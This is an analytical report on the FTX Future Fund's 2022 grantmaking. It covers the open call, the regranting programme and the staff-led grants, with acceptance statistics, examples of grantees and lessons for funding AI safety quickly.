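# The FTX Future Fund's 2022 grantmaking as a precedent for rapid AI safety funding

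## What the Future Fund was and what it set out to test

The FTX Future Fund was the FTX Foundation's grantmaking arm for long-term causes. It opened on 28 February 2022, planning to give away at least $100 million by the end of the year, and ended in November when FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that funded it, collapsed. Its staff made grants and investments at a pace few new foundations attempt, and AI safety was one of their main interests.

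A cryptocurrency fortune went to such causes partly because of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of helping others that do the most good per dollar or hour. Many people in EA are also longtermists, who believe that improving the long-run future, including by preventing catastrophe, is a key moral priority. They therefore fund work to reduce the risks from engineered pandemics, nuclear war and very capable AI systems. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to keep such AI systems from doing catastrophic harm.

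In late 2026, donors again face the question of how fast to give away a sudden fortune. Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, has listed on the stock market, and its seven co-founders have promised to donate shares worth $112 billion at the listing price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their own shares until spring 2027, so donors and charities have some months to decide how to handle the money.

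### Who paid and who decided

Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of FTX, supplied most of the money. According to *Announcing the Future Fund* (Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and colleagues, 2022), he had set out at 20 to "earn to give", or make as much money as possible in order to donate it. Caroline Ellison, Gary Wang and Nishad Singh, three senior colleagues from his companies, also made major contributions. Kahn (2022) reported in *Sam Bankman-Fried pledged billions to charity* that estimates had at one point put Bankman-Fried's fortune above $22 billion, and that he had committed to giving all of it away over time.

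Four people ran the fund at launch: Nick Beckstead, Leopold Aschenbrenner, William MacAskill and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Beckstead, the chief executive, had long made grants at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation close to effective altruism (EA) and financed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Aschenbrenner had graduated from Columbia University the year before. The economist Tyler Cowen, in Marginal Revolution's *Announcing the Future Fund*, called him a driving force behind the project. MacAskill is an Oxford philosopher and a founder of EA. By the end of June, Avital Balwit had joined the team, which also had an outstanding offer to one more person.

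The group was very small for these sums. The minimum goal of $100 million in ten months came to $25 million for each of the four, and Beckstead and his colleagues said they could in principle give up to $1 billion in 2022, or $250 million each. Outside reviewers, people at FTX and former colleagues at Open Philanthropy helped them. Large foundations employ programme officers, who specialise in a single field. The group chose to do without them at first because it did not yet know which fields held enough good projects to justify specialising.

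Aschenbrenner later described the fund to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel as a "startup foundation". He said the team had hoped to give away billions and rethink philanthropy from first principles, and that he worked 70-hour weeks for almost a year. The fund also resembled a start-up in how it handled small matters. Three days after launch, a prospective applicant asked in the comments under the announcement whether the fund would pay overhead costs. Ramakrishnan replied four days later that it would, and within hours Beckstead added that for colleges and universities the fund would follow Open Philanthropy's rule and cap overhead at 10% of direct costs.

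The evidence on the fund's independence from its donor is mixed. Aschenbrenner told Patel that the fund was a separate entity and did not work with the exchange. In the same interview, he said that he and Bankman-Fried had fallen out by the end because he had objected that some biosecurity grants were not cost-effective, while Bankman-Fried liked them for being "cool and flashy". This is one person's account, given after Bankman-Fried was disgraced. If it is right, Bankman-Fried took an interest in particular grants, and the staff were not entirely free to make their own decisions.

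### What the team meant by a test

At launch, Beckstead and colleagues gave their primary goal for 2022 as "bold and decisive tests of highly scalable funding models". Four months later, in *Future Fund June 2022 Update*, they called these "bold and decisive tests of new funding models". A funding model here is a procedure for finding projects and choosing which to fund. A scalable one can move far more money without a matching rise in staff time, which was important because the team had four people and might have a billion dollars to spend.

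The Future Fund gave out money through three main channels. In the open call, anyone could apply through a public form until a deadline. In regranting, outside individuals called regrantors received budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars and recommended grants, which the staff approved unless their checks turned up a problem. In staff-led grantmaking, the team found and decided on grants itself.

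Only the open call and regranting were experiments. The team also made staff-led grants to projects it came across and thought were good, as foundations have always done. By June, these grants accounted for $73 million of the $132 million total, so more than half of the money went out by a conventional route, though unusually quickly. Citing the full $132 million as the result of a new way of giving therefore overstates how much the experiments distributed.

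The launch plan also proposed offering large prizes for specific results and recruiting founders for projects the team wanted to exist. Beckstead and his colleagues thought recruiting founders might well become their main work of the year. By the end of June, the prizes were still drafts, and the team was only starting to plan and recruit for its first start-up.

The team began with decentralised methods because it could set them up quickly, they promised a lot of output for little staff time, and outsiders might see opportunities that the staff would miss. The staff also wanted to find out how many good project ideas a closer look at their fields would turn up, which Beckstead and colleagues named as a major uncertainty. This is close to the question of absorptive capacity, or how much money a field can spend in a given time before the value of each further dollar falls sharply. A broad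 call for proposals is a rough way to test this, because the result depends on who hears about the call and has time to respond.

They also said in advance what they would do with the results. If a model worked, they would continue or expand it. If a bold experiment failed, they hoped to be convinced that they should try something entirely different. If decentralised giving as a whole disappointed, they would lean towards starting projects themselves. Foundations rarely make such commitments in public, and this makes the 2022 record more useful than the usual list of grants.

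In June, Beckstead and colleagues listed what they were trying to learn about each funding model: its cost-effectiveness, the hours it took from staff and others, how far it could grow, and whether it led them to grants they would not otherwise have known about. The last measure only partly shows what would have happened to a project without the grant. It probably overstates the fund's impact, because a project new to one funder could still have found money elsewhere. The team planned more thorough estimates of cost-effectiveness for later in the year.

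A reader, Parker Whitfill, proposed a stricter test in a comment under the June update. If the staff scored applications, they could compare projects just above the funding line with projects just below it. These projects should be much alike apart from the grant, so a later difference in their achievements would be a fair estimate of what the money did. Economists call this a regression discontinuity design. Someone would have to assess both the successful and the rejected applicants after a few years, but the fund had four months left.

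The experiment was also narrower than the fund's ambitions suggest. At launch, another reader asked what the Future Fund would add, given that Open Philanthropy already funded much of the same work and did not seem short of money. Beckstead replied that the two had a very similar worldview and that the fund's work was "highly continuous" with Open Philanthropy's. He pointed to the open call, regranting and perhaps prizes as ways to launch projects that would not have happened otherwise. The fund was therefore testing new procedures run by people who already agreed with Open Philanthropy about what was worth funding, so it was not much of a test of whether people with different priorities would find better projects.

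### From launch to resignation

| Date in 2022 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The fund opens, with an open call and a regranting pilot of about 20 people |
| 21 March | The open call closes after three weeks |
| Early April | Regranting widens to more than 100 regrantors |
| End of June | The team publishes its first report: 262 grants and investments, about $132 million |
| 1 September | The total of awards reaches $160 million, by the usual reading |
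| End of September | Planned end of the regranting trial, with a review to follow |
| 10 November | The whole team resigns |

Sources disagree about how much the fund had awarded by September. Kahn gives the total as $160 million. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) attributes $160 million in commitments to the fund's staff alone and adds more than $50 million from regrantors. The lower total implies growth of $28 million since the June report, in which the team had said that about $25 million of further grants were likely soon. The higher total implies growth of about $78 million over the same summer, when no open call was running. The lower total looks more plausible, but the arithmetic does not settle it.

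These totals count money awarded, not money paid. The fund offered $7.5 million to Our World in Data, which publishes research and data on global problems, but its trustees declined the money after their own due diligence, its founder told Kahn. Other grantees had accepted awards but were still waiting for some or all of the money in November. EA Forum's *Future Fund*, a short reference entry, puts the grants made over the fund's life at around $100 million, less than the team had counted by June. The gap may be money that was awarded but not paid.

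Sources also disagree by a day about when the team resigned. Kahn dates the resignation to Friday 11 November. Reynolds (2022), in *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*, dates it to Thursday, which is almost certainly right because the article appeared shortly after eight on Friday morning in New York. In their resignation statement, the five team members wrote that they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the fund, and that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its committed grants.

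### Speed, abundance and source

The fund lasted 255 days from launch to resignation. A one-year research grant made in April would still have been running when the fund ended. Beckstead and colleagues wrote in June that it was too early to judge several of the most important outcomes, such as whether newly launched projects were heading in a good direction. They planned to review the regranting trial systematically once it finished, but the collapse came about six weeks after that date. The record is even more limited as a precedent for AI safety, since only about $20 million of the $132 million went to AI.

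A second difficulty, which would have remained even if the fund had lasted longer, is that the fund was unusual in three ways at once. It made decisions quickly and with little investigation, it had plenty of money compared with the people and projects ready to use it, and that money turned out to be "essentially looted" from FTX's customers, in the words of Fortune (2025). Fortune also found no evidence that anyone at the fund knew this or did anything illegal. When somebody says that 2022 went well or badly, it matters a good deal which of these three features they mean.

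Speed is the easiest to consider on its own. Aschenbrenner told Patel that academics used to waiting six months wrote in to say how quick and straightforward the process was. If speed did harm, the harm should appear as poor choices, either funding projects that a slower reviewer would have turned down or missing good ones in haste. The bankruptcy is not evidence about either kind of mistake, because a slow foundation with the same donor would also have broken its promises in November, though it would probably have made fewer by then.

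Abundant funding affects more than the grants themselves, because people behave differently when they believe money is easy to get. *The funding conversation we left unfinished*, an essay written in anticipation of the Anthropic money, recalls that the EA community was just starting to reckon with how much its mood had changed when FTX collapsed. Attention then turned to the collapse, so the debate about abundance stopped early, for reasons that had little to do with its merits.

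The speed, the abundance and the fraud cannot be cleanly separated. Four people had at least $100 million to give away in ten months, so they had to decide fast or let others decide for them. The abundance came partly from the fraud, since some of what looked like a donor's wealth belonged to other people. Some evidence is less affected by this problem. Grants that later funders made quickly with honest money are evidence about speed without the fraud. The June report predates the collapse by more than four months, so hindsight about the donor cannot have influenced its account of the fund's methods, although the fund was assessing its own work.

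## The open call of March 2022

The Future Fund's open call began on launch day, 28 February 2022, and closed at the end of 21 March. Applicants could ask for money for a charity, a company or their own research, and submit several proposals. Beckstead and colleagues later wrote that the plan was to say what the fund wanted, give many examples, make the form quick, and "get the word out with Twitter blitz". They received over 1,700 applications and funded 69.

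### What applicants had to do

The examples were on a public list of project ideas that the fund wanted somebody to take up. To lengthen the list, the team held a one-week competition and offered $5,000 for each idea good enough to add. It received close to 1,000 entries, about twice as many as it expected (Beckstead, 2022, *Awards for the Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*). One winning idea, from Elizabeth Barnes, was a company that would supply high-quality human data to researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Beckstead wrote that no entry seemed worth more than the prize, that the team already knew most of the ideas it liked, and that the competition had taken a fair amount of work.

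Beckstead also announced the winning ideas too late for the open call, three days after applications closed. Applicants could have read the entries earlier in the comments on *The Future Fund's Project Ideas Competition*. But there were hundreds, and readers complained that they could not filter them by subject.

Applicants filled in a Google form, naming the most impressive thing they had done in their careers and estimating how much money a year the project could use "at maximum scale down the road". Anyone launching a new organisation also had to submit a one-minute video following the guidelines of Y Combinator, a start-up investor. Beckstead and colleagues set no upper limit on requests, though the fund's application page gave a minimum of $100,000.

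Individuals probably found applying easier than institutions did. In the comments under the launch announcement, someone helping academics to apply reported that the form rejected their institution's Google accounts because of a security setting that blocked file uploads. Universities also needed the foundation's legal name and proof of its charitable status before they could register it as a sponsor. An administrator at the University of California, Santa Cruz, was still asking for these on 10 May, seven weeks after the deadline.

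Beyond Twitter, *Open Thread 214* (2022) on Astral Codex Ten, a popular blog with a large following in EA, shared the call and advised readers to apply if they had a suitable project. The post went up the day before the ideas competition closed, so anyone who first heard of the fund there had about two weeks to write a proposal.

### The 14-day promise

The fund stated on its website, "We aim to arrive at decisions on most proposals within 14 days." It would probably approve a request within a week if the request was for less than $1 million and the staff understood it, liked it and saw no potential for major harm. Larger grants, and grants that affected whole communities, would go through a separate, slower process.

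Two people reviewed each application, according to *Some clarifications on the Future Fund's approach to grantmaking* (Beckstead, 2022). For most of the projects the fund supported, at least two outside experts in the field also read the application. Staff made rough numerical estimates of a grant's value only in a minority of cases, mainly when they disagreed about a large grant. More often they considered whether the applicant was working on a key problem, how concrete the plans were, and how fast the project could sensibly grow.

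The 14 days, counted from the deadline, ended on 4 April. Beckstead and colleagues later estimated that about 12% of applications, or roughly 200, needed more time. About 30 were still open on 21 April, and about 1% of the total, or 17, on 10 May. Meanwhile, applicants publicly compared what they had heard from the fund. Some of the fund's emails had bounced or gone to spam folders. One person who had submitted two proposals received a single rejection and was not told which proposal it was for. Another expected an answer by 20 April but heard nothing until he complained under Beckstead's post three weeks later.

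A commenter, Irena K, argued that the delays showed that the fund had misjudged either its own capacity or the difficulty of the work. Beckstead replied that the team had promised to decide most cases in 14 days and had done so, which was literally true. But the 88% decided on time mainly reflects how fast the team rejected applications, because it rejected 96% of all applicants and most of those decisions were easy. The overall figure could still have been 88% if all 69 successful applicants had waited longer than two weeks. The late cases were more complex, in less familiar fields, for larger sums or submitted close to the deadline, which probably describes many of the applications with a real chance. The team said that it approved some of the most obvious ones very quickly, but it did not publish a typical waiting time for successful applicants, which would have been more useful than the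 88% figure to anyone who wants to copy the procedure.

The deadline also put pressure on the staff. Reading each application twice meant about 3,400 readings, most of them in the five weeks between launch and 4 April. Beckstead and colleagues called the exercise "pretty time-consuming and distracting" and gave the 14-day target as one reason.

To save time, the fund gave almost none of the rejected applicants a reason. Beckstead thought that detailed feedback to more than 1,600 people would reduce the fund's output that year, and that careless wording could lead to public rows or threats of lawsuits. Robert Wiblin, a commenter who agreed with him, guessed that proper feedback might reduce an applicant's chance of funding by 30% or 50%, because the staff would get through fewer grants. John Maxwell described a quicker method used by TripleByte, a recruitment company where he had worked. It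 sent every candidate feedback made largely of prewritten paragraphs, which an interviewer picked by ticking boxes in about 30 seconds. At that speed, answering all the Future Fund's rejected applicants would have taken about 14 hours, plus the time to write the paragraphs. Wiblin conceded that choosing a main reason from a list would probably be fine.

### From 1,700 applications to 69 grants

According to Beckstead and colleagues, first reviewers gave 43% of applications a score of at least 4 out of 10, and the fund supported 9% of those. They gave 20% of all applications a score of at least 6, and the fund supported 18% of those. The table estimates the number of applications in each group, assuming exactly 1,700 in total.

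| First reviewer's score | Applications | Grants, best estimate | Grants, range that rounding allows | Success rate, best estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 or more | 340 | 61 | 59 to 64 | 18% |
| 4 to just under 6 | 391 | 5 | 0 to 10 | about 1% |
| Below 4 | 969 | 3 | 0 to 7 | 0.3% |
| All | 1,700 | 69 | 69 | 4% |

The first row covers 20% of the 1,700 applications, or 340, and 18% of those, or 61, received grants. The second row covers 43%, or 731, and 9% of those, or 66, received grants. The 66 include the 61 in the first row, so the second row adds about 5. The other 3 of the 69 grants must have gone to applications with scores below 4.

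The estimates in the two lower rows are weak because the published percentages are whole numbers. A reported 9% could be anything from 8.5% to 9.5%, a difference of about seven grants on 731 applications. Either of the lower groups could have received no grants, but not both, since at most 64 grants went to the top group and at least 5 must have gone elsewhere. If the fund received somewhat more than 1,700 applications, the top group's number rises a little. In every case, at least 85% of the grants went to the top fifth.

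So most of the sorting happened at the first reading. If the team had dropped every application that scored below 6, it would have avoided a second look at about 1,360 of them and lost about 8 of its 69 grants. This might have been a good trade, depending on how good those eight were. Unusual projects can easily get a low score from one reader and a high one from another, and the fund did not publish scores for individual grants, so readers cannot identify the eight. The pattern also does not prove that the first reviewers judged well, because their scores may have influenced the final decision if their colleagues could see them.

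The harder choices came within the top group, where the team still rejected about four out of five applications. This fits its complaint that it spent much of its time debating borderline cases. It also complicates Parker Whitfill's proposal to compare projects just above the funding line with projects just below it. No cut-off in the first score decided which projects got funded, so a researcher would have needed a later score or a record of the discussions.

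The 4% acceptance rate is weak evidence that the fund was strict. Beckstead and colleagues wrote that a large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's goals, and that applications clearly within its areas of interest were accepted much more often, though they gave no figure for those. Linch wrote in the comments on Beckstead's *Some clarifications* that an acceptance rate depends heavily on who hears about the money. His example was a Walmart opening in Washington, DC, that reportedly rejected 97.4% of job applicants in 2014, a slightly higher rejection rate than the Future Fund's.

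The team gave the total for the 69 grants as both $26 million and $27 million. The second figure fits better with its other totals, since subtracting about $31 million in regranting and $73 million in staff-led grants from the overall $132 million leaves about $28 million. On that figure, the average award was about $390,000, but 14 grants of $500,000 or more accounted for $15 million. Biosecurity received the most money, with 16 grants worth $12 million. AI received 15 grants worth $5 million, which is a small sample for anyone interested mainly in AI safety.

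Beckstead corrected a claim that the foundation would probably pay out $100 million within two weeks of the deadline, explaining that this was the minimum for the year, not for the first call. Still, the fund was ready to give away far more that year, so a lack of money is unlikely to be why the call stopped at $27 million. The staff ran out of applications they thought were worth funding, which is at most a rough sign of how much money the field could absorb.

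### What the team had hoped for

The team thought the call went "somewhat worse than expected" overall, though it considered the return on its time and money reasonable. The biggest disappointment was the shortage of new founders. Beckstead and colleagues had imagined that technology entrepreneurs who had read *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on threats to humanity's survival, might start projects if somebody explained what to build and made the money easy to get, but few did. Most of the applications that interested the staff came from people in EA or already working on the same problems.

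People in EA did somewhat better than the team expected. The staff had feared that they would mostly see proposals that other EA funders had already seen, but they received some large, new ones. The team believed that the project list played a major role in shaping a few of the successful applications, including one for expert surveys and one to forecast the trends that Our World in Data tracks. Biosecurity applicants brought projects that the fund might not otherwise have considered, such as better protective equipment and new ways to inactivate viruses. In most other areas, applicants brought fewer such projects than the team had hoped.

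The team was also disappointed to receive a number of requests for tens or even hundreds of millions of dollars at the outset. It had wanted projects that could start small, show that they worked, and then grow to use very large sums. The team was partly responsible for these requests. Beckstead and colleagues had announced that they were particularly keen on "massively scalable" projects, which they defined by how much money they could spend each year, and had set no limit on requests. The application form also included a question about annual spending at maximum scale. One applicant asked whether this meant revenue, grant money or the value of the social impact, but no answer appeared under the announcement. A question about the smallest sum needed to show whether the idea worked might have drawn better proposals.

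The staff also found many applications "shoehorned" into the fund's areas of interest, but they did not count them, so it is unclear how common this was. It probably happened because the fund had published a list of what it wanted to pay for, promised a lot of money, and given people only three weeks to apply. Relabelling an existing project was much quicker than inventing a new one. This is less serious than the gaming that some people later alleged, and it need not be dishonest, but it makes the 1,700 applications a poor guide to how many people wanted to work on these problems.

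Many applications were also too vague. The staff preferred first drafts and prototypes to abstract descriptions. They also wanted people in EA to propose more work that would help the world directly and less that would build the movement. They had published some open-ended ideas in newer fields, such as space governance, to see what people would propose, but got less than they hoped for.

The open call took the team about twice as much time as planned. The team estimated that its other activities produced more than twice as much value per hour, and that regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar. Neither estimate includes applicants' time. If each application took ten hours to write, which is only a guess, the unsuccessful ones took about 16,000 hours, or eight years of full-time work. Some applicants may have later used their plans elsewhere, but without feedback they had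 little help improving them.

### Was three weeks long enough?

Less than a day after the June report appeared, a reader called Locke_USA objected to its finding about outside founders. The reader asked whether three weeks was enough for people outside EA's networks, especially those with full-time jobs, to come up with a coherent, fundable idea. If not, the reader argued, the results should not change anyone's mind very much about whether such founders exist.

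Another reader, Minh Nguyen, replied that he had not heard of the fund until mid-April, although he was connected to EA, followed Bankman-Fried on Twitter, and was preparing an application for a different fellowship. He found the fund by chance, through a retweet from Reddit co-founder Alexis Ohanian.

The call probably reached many people outside the core of the EA community, since a large majority of applications had little to do with the fund's aims. But people could hear about it in time and still be unable to prepare a good application. A founder from another industry would have had to learn about a new field, choose a problem, perhaps find a partner, and decide whether to leave a job. An EA researcher who had been thinking about a project for a year needed only to write it down. The call therefore mostly tested how many people already had a project nearly ready. The low number of outside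 founders could mean that few such people exist or that they needed three months instead of three weeks, and the fund's data cannot show which.

Some weak evidence supports the more pessimistic reading. The fund also had an "expression of interest" form, which asked for less commitment than a full application. The team found this and its other public forms for collecting ideas and recommendations less useful than it had hoped, and discontinued them. But a form is still a passive method, and looking for promising founders and talking to them over several months, as the team had planned to do later in the year, would have been a fairer test.

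The staff listed four changes that they would consider in another round:

- spending less time on borderline applications
- making applicants write more concretely about what they would do, and how it would improve humanity's chances of surviving and flourishing
- collecting more information about applicants' existing funding and their applications elsewhere
- relying more on outside contractors or regrantors for the reviews

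These changes would mostly have reduced the burden on staff and improved their information. The third matters for judging the results of the 2022 call, because without good information about other funding, staff could not easily tell which projects would have gone ahead anyway. None of the four would have given outsiders more time. The team said in June that it had no plans for another open call in the next few months, and the fund closed before it held one.

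### Five of the grantees

Beckstead and colleagues highlighted several open-call grants as examples. Five of them give a fair idea of the range and together received $4.25 million, about a sixth of the total.

| Grantee | Award | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Lionel Levine, Cornell University | $1.5 million | Research on AI alignment theory with students and collaborators |
| SecureBio | $1.2 million | Key staff for work on preventing and detecting pandemics |
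| Non-trivial Pursuits | $1 million | Launch of a careers and skills programme for students |
| Ray Amjad | $300,000 | A new organisation to find talented young people worldwide |
| Apollo Academic Surveys | $250,000 | Surveys of academic experts, with free results online |

The fund chose these five examples itself, so they are probably better than average. It described them in its June report, about three months after the main round of decisions, when there was little to report except what the money was for. The report therefore contains no results for any of them, and it offers little help in judging how much the grants contributed to anything they have achieved since.

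Apollo is the best example of the published list working as the team intended. The list included an idea called "expert polling for everything", which the staff believed had played a major role in shaping Apollo's project. But a survey is useful only if somebody relies on it. It would be easy to count the surveys Apollo published, but much harder to find out whether any of them changed a government's or funder's decision.

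Levine's grant matters most for AI safety. He was a mathematician at an established university, and the team named his application as the notable AI alignment project that it might not otherwise have considered. His award was also nearly a third of the open call's AI funding. In September 2022, in the discussion of *What should Future Fund regrantors fund?* (DC, 2022), a commenter called aogara wrote that he had been working at Levine's lab and was looking for money for research and community building in technical AI safety. The comment does not establish whether the grant had paid for his work, or what the lab went on to discover.

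Amjad's talent search and Non-trivial both aimed to influence young people's careers, so their results would take years to appear. A 17-year-old who took part in 2022 would be about 21 in late 2026, and probably still at university or in a first job. The organisers could count participants and track what they studied. To learn what the programmes changed, they would also need to track similar students who did not take part, because talented teenagers who look for career help often do well without it.

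SecureBio's grant had the more concrete purpose of helping it hire staff for three projects. These were universal screening of orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody could buy the ingredients of a dangerous virus unnoticed; an early warning system for new outbreaks; and better protective equipment for essential workers. SecureBio could confirm from its own records whether it hired the staff. It is much harder to judge whether their work made a pandemic less likely, since most years pass without one anyway.

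The date of payment mattered to every grantee. Under US bankruptcy law, MalaysiaNow (2023) reported, a court could order recipients to return money received within 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. FTX filed in November, so the 90 days reached back to August. An open-call grantee who got a decision in April and the full sum by July was outside that period, but one paid in instalments might have received a later payment within it, or never received that payment.

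The other grantees are harder to trace because the fund's public database was not always reliable. In September 2022, Vipul Naik commented under the launch announcement that a grant to Michael Robkin, whose work on protective equipment was among the open call's successes, appeared in the full list but not when he filtered it by open-call grants or by staff-led ones. A $470,000 grant to Charity Entrepreneurship, visible on 31 August, had disappeared from the website.

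## Regranting through more than a hundred outside grantmakers

The open call relied on people hearing about the Future Fund and applying to it. In the regranting programme, the fund gave budgets to outsiders and paid them to look for projects. The staff liked the results better, and in June Beckstead and colleagues called regranting "the model we're currently most excited about". By mid-June, regrantors had made 60 of the fund's 76 AI grants, worth $11 million of the $20 million it had given to the field.

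### From budget to payment

When the Future Fund announced the programme, it had already invited 21 people to try it. Anyone else who wanted a budget had to recommend at least one grant through a public form and fill in a short expression of interest. People could also nominate somebody they knew. By early April, the fund had more than 100 regrantors.

The staff wanted people with good ideas that they themselves would probably miss, and they favoured those who did not already have easy access to money. They warned that many of the people in EA whom they most admired would get no budget. They also filled some places by lot. Beckstead and colleagues did not give the share, but they said the lottery let them compare different versions of the programme and helped prevent quarrels over who got in, presumably because people mind losing a draw less than losing a contest.

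At launch, regrantors' budgets typically ranged from $250,000 to a few million dollars. When the programme widened, the minimum fell to $100,000, and more budgets were near the bottom of the range than the top. The fund set aside over $100 million, or roughly $1 million per regrantor, so a few large budgets must have raised the average. Each budget expired after six months.

A regrantor found a person or project, talked to them, settled on a sum and recommended the grant to the fund. The fund's staff presumed they would approve it and looked mainly for reasons not to. They checked for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the community, and made sure the grant fitted the foundation's charitable purposes and tax status. They usually finished within 72 hours, and the foundation then paid the grantee. Regrantors got some basic guidance but otherwise worked alone. The staff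 were less likely to approve money for organisations that EA funders already commonly supported, because they mainly wanted to find new things.

A commenter who already made grants in AI alignment worried about the conflict-of-interest rule, because several of their most promising grants had come through personal connections and a ban on funding acquaintances would have blocked them. The Future Fund replied that regrantors could fund people they knew if they disclosed any conflict, though staff might still refuse. These cases must have been hard to judge, since a regrantor who funds a former colleague may have useful knowledge of that person's abilities or may be doing a friend a favour, and the written recommendation could look much the same either way.

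The fund paid regrantors according to the volume and quality of their grants. Part of the pay depended on whether the fund later chose to support the same projects itself. This gave regrantors a reason to care what happened after the first grant, although it also rewarded them for guessing the staff's tastes. Regrantors who had used their budgets well could get larger ones. Over half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, so most were not spending for the sake of it, even though they were paid by volume and had a deadline.

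The fund also signed up more than 50 grant recommenders. They could propose grants through a short form, and the staff gave their opinions some weight, but they had no budget. A regrantor could tell a promising student that the money would very likely come through within days, while a recommender could only offer to recommend the grant. Because the fund assigned the two roles partly at random, it could learn whether having a budget makes people look harder for projects. Beckstead and colleagues did not compare the two groups in June.

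### $31 million in fifteen weeks

Regrantors made 168 grants and investments worth about $31 million between the start of the pilot in late February and mid-June. The averages in the table are calculated from rounded totals, and the rounding also makes the three groups add up to slightly more than the overall total.

| Size of grant | Number | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $50,000 | 110 | $2 million | about $18,000 |
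| $50,000 to $500,000 | 47 | $7 million | about $150,000 |
| $500,000 or more | 11 | $23 million | about $2.1 million |
| All | 168 | $31 million | about $185,000 |

Most of the $31 million went to a handful of organisations, although many of the grants were small. Eleven grants accounted for nearly three-quarters of the total, and the 110 smallest together came to about as much as one average grant in the top group.

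The trial was due to run from early April to the end of September. By mid-June, about 40% of that time had passed and regrantors had awarded about 30% of the money, some of it during the pilot. This was a reasonable start for people new to the job. ChainCatcher's disputed figure of more than $50 million from regrantors by September, if right, suggests that they did not speed up much afterwards. They would have awarded about $19 million in eleven weeks, or $1.7 million a week, compared with $2 million a week up to mid-June. At that pace, the trial would have ended with little more than half of its money awarded.

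The 72-hour approval is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the whole programme could spend, because it shortened only the last step, and regrantors spent most of the time finding somebody to fund. Regrantors also varied widely in how many grants they made. If there were only slightly more than 100 of them, about 50 people made all 168 grants, an average of three or four each. Some used up their budgets and received new ones. Beckstead and colleagues did not say why the other regrantors had made no grants. Regrantors worked part-time, and many had been in the programme for only ten weeks. Some may have found nothing good enough to fund, in which case making no grants was good judgement.

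Over the same period, the fund's own staff awarded $73 million in 25 grants. A funder that mainly wants to spend a lot of money quickly would do better to have a few people make large grants. Regrantors instead provided a larger number and variety of grants. At their early pace, they would have given away about $105 million in a full year, roughly a tenth of the $1 billion the fund had thought it might spend in 2022. To spend $1 billion through regranting, the fund would have needed about ten times as many active regrantors, or much larger grants from the ones it had.

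Regranting for AI safety mostly meant funding individuals. The largest AI project was Elicit, a research assistant, for which the non-profit Ought received $5 million. If the fund counted that grant under AI, the other 59 AI grants shared about $6 million. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 let university students spend the summer on research and study, primarily in AI safety. Andi Peng received $42,600 for her salary and computing costs while she worked on alignment, and Thomas Kwa received $37,500 for AI safety research. Regrantors also funded competitions, including one that offered $50,000 in prizes at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for methods of detecting whether a neural network will suddenly change its behaviour under certain unknown conditions.

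Regrantors made only 11 biosecurity grants, worth $1 million, although the Future Fund had found $12 million worth of biosecurity projects through its open call. This may just reflect who the regrantors were. People in a decentralised programme find projects through their own interests and acquaintances, so a group with many AI researchers and few virologists will mostly find AI work to fund.

### What the staff made of the grants

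Beckstead and colleagues thought most of the regrants were opportunities they would not otherwise have known about, and that these seemed about as good as the projects they funded in other ways. Their checks turned up few proposals that looked harmful or inappropriate, though they said they might also have rejected some worthwhile grants out of caution. They saw little of the interpersonal drama they had feared. Some regrantors said the programme had changed how they saw their role in the world, and one described a first grant that led someone from the start-up world to found a non-profit.

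The staff also estimated that about 80% of the money went to grants they would probably have been happy to make without giving the regrantor's judgement special weight. They offered this as evidence that regrantors were not wasting money, and it is fairly good evidence of that, but it also suggests that regrantors mostly helped by finding grants the staff liked once they saw them. The fund hoped regranting would make up for its own blind spots, which a grant can only do if the staff would have turned it down on their own judgement. About $6 million went to such grants, and Beckstead and colleagues did not identify them or say how they compared with the rest.

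The 80% figure has two further weaknesses. It is a share of money, so it mostly reflects the 11 large grants, and the staff may have deferred much more often on the small ones. The staff also knew that somebody they had chosen for good judgement had recommended each grant. A recommendation is hard to ignore after reading it, so they may have overestimated how readily they would have approved the grants without one.

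At least one other funder wanted to pay for the kind of small career grant that regrantors made most often. In the comments, Linch encouraged people who might be good at technical AI safety research to apply to the Long-Term Future Fund, a separate EA grantmaker, for money to build their skills. He said the fund had more capacity to assess such proposals than many individual regrantors. Regrantors' large or urgent grants are therefore more likely to have made a difference.

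The grant to Braden Leach is the clearest example of urgency. A regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Leach, then a law student at Berkeley, and offered him funding to work on biosecurity full time. Leach also had an offer from a law firm and had to answer it soon. The fund approved the grant within 24 hours, and he turned the firm down. He received $175,000 to research and write at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security.

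Speed probably decided the outcome in this case, and even the open call's two weeks might have been too slow. But Leach's grant was the largest of more than 30 for training and career changes, the smallest of which was $1,450, and the fund chose to publicise it. Most students who want to spend a summer learning about AI safety do not have an employer waiting for an answer, so a reply in three weeks would usually be almost as good as one in three days. The grant also depended on the regrantor reading an obscure paper and thinking of offering its author a job, which no approval process could have replaced.

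The staff expected regranting to save them even more time compared with the open call in future, because much of the work had gone into setting up the programme. Dominik Peters, a reader, asked under the report whether the fund's estimates of value for time counted the regrantors' hours. The staff did not answer there, but Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that a fair comparison would be difficult either way, since an open call presumably takes much more of the applicants' time.

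Peters's question matters because regrantors did most of the ordinary work of a foundation. They looked for candidates, interviewed them and judged their plans. Moving this work outside the Future Fund reduced its staff's hours much more than the total hours spent. That may have been the right trade for a team of five with $100 million to give away. A funder estimating how much money and time regranting takes would have to include the regrantors' pay and unpaid time, but the fund gave no figure for either.

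### The private list

The fund did not publish its regrantors' names. Shortly after the June report, a reader called quinn asked for a list with contact details, arranged by subject, so that someone working on better forecasting, for example, could write to every regrantor interested in it. Most replies opposed the idea.

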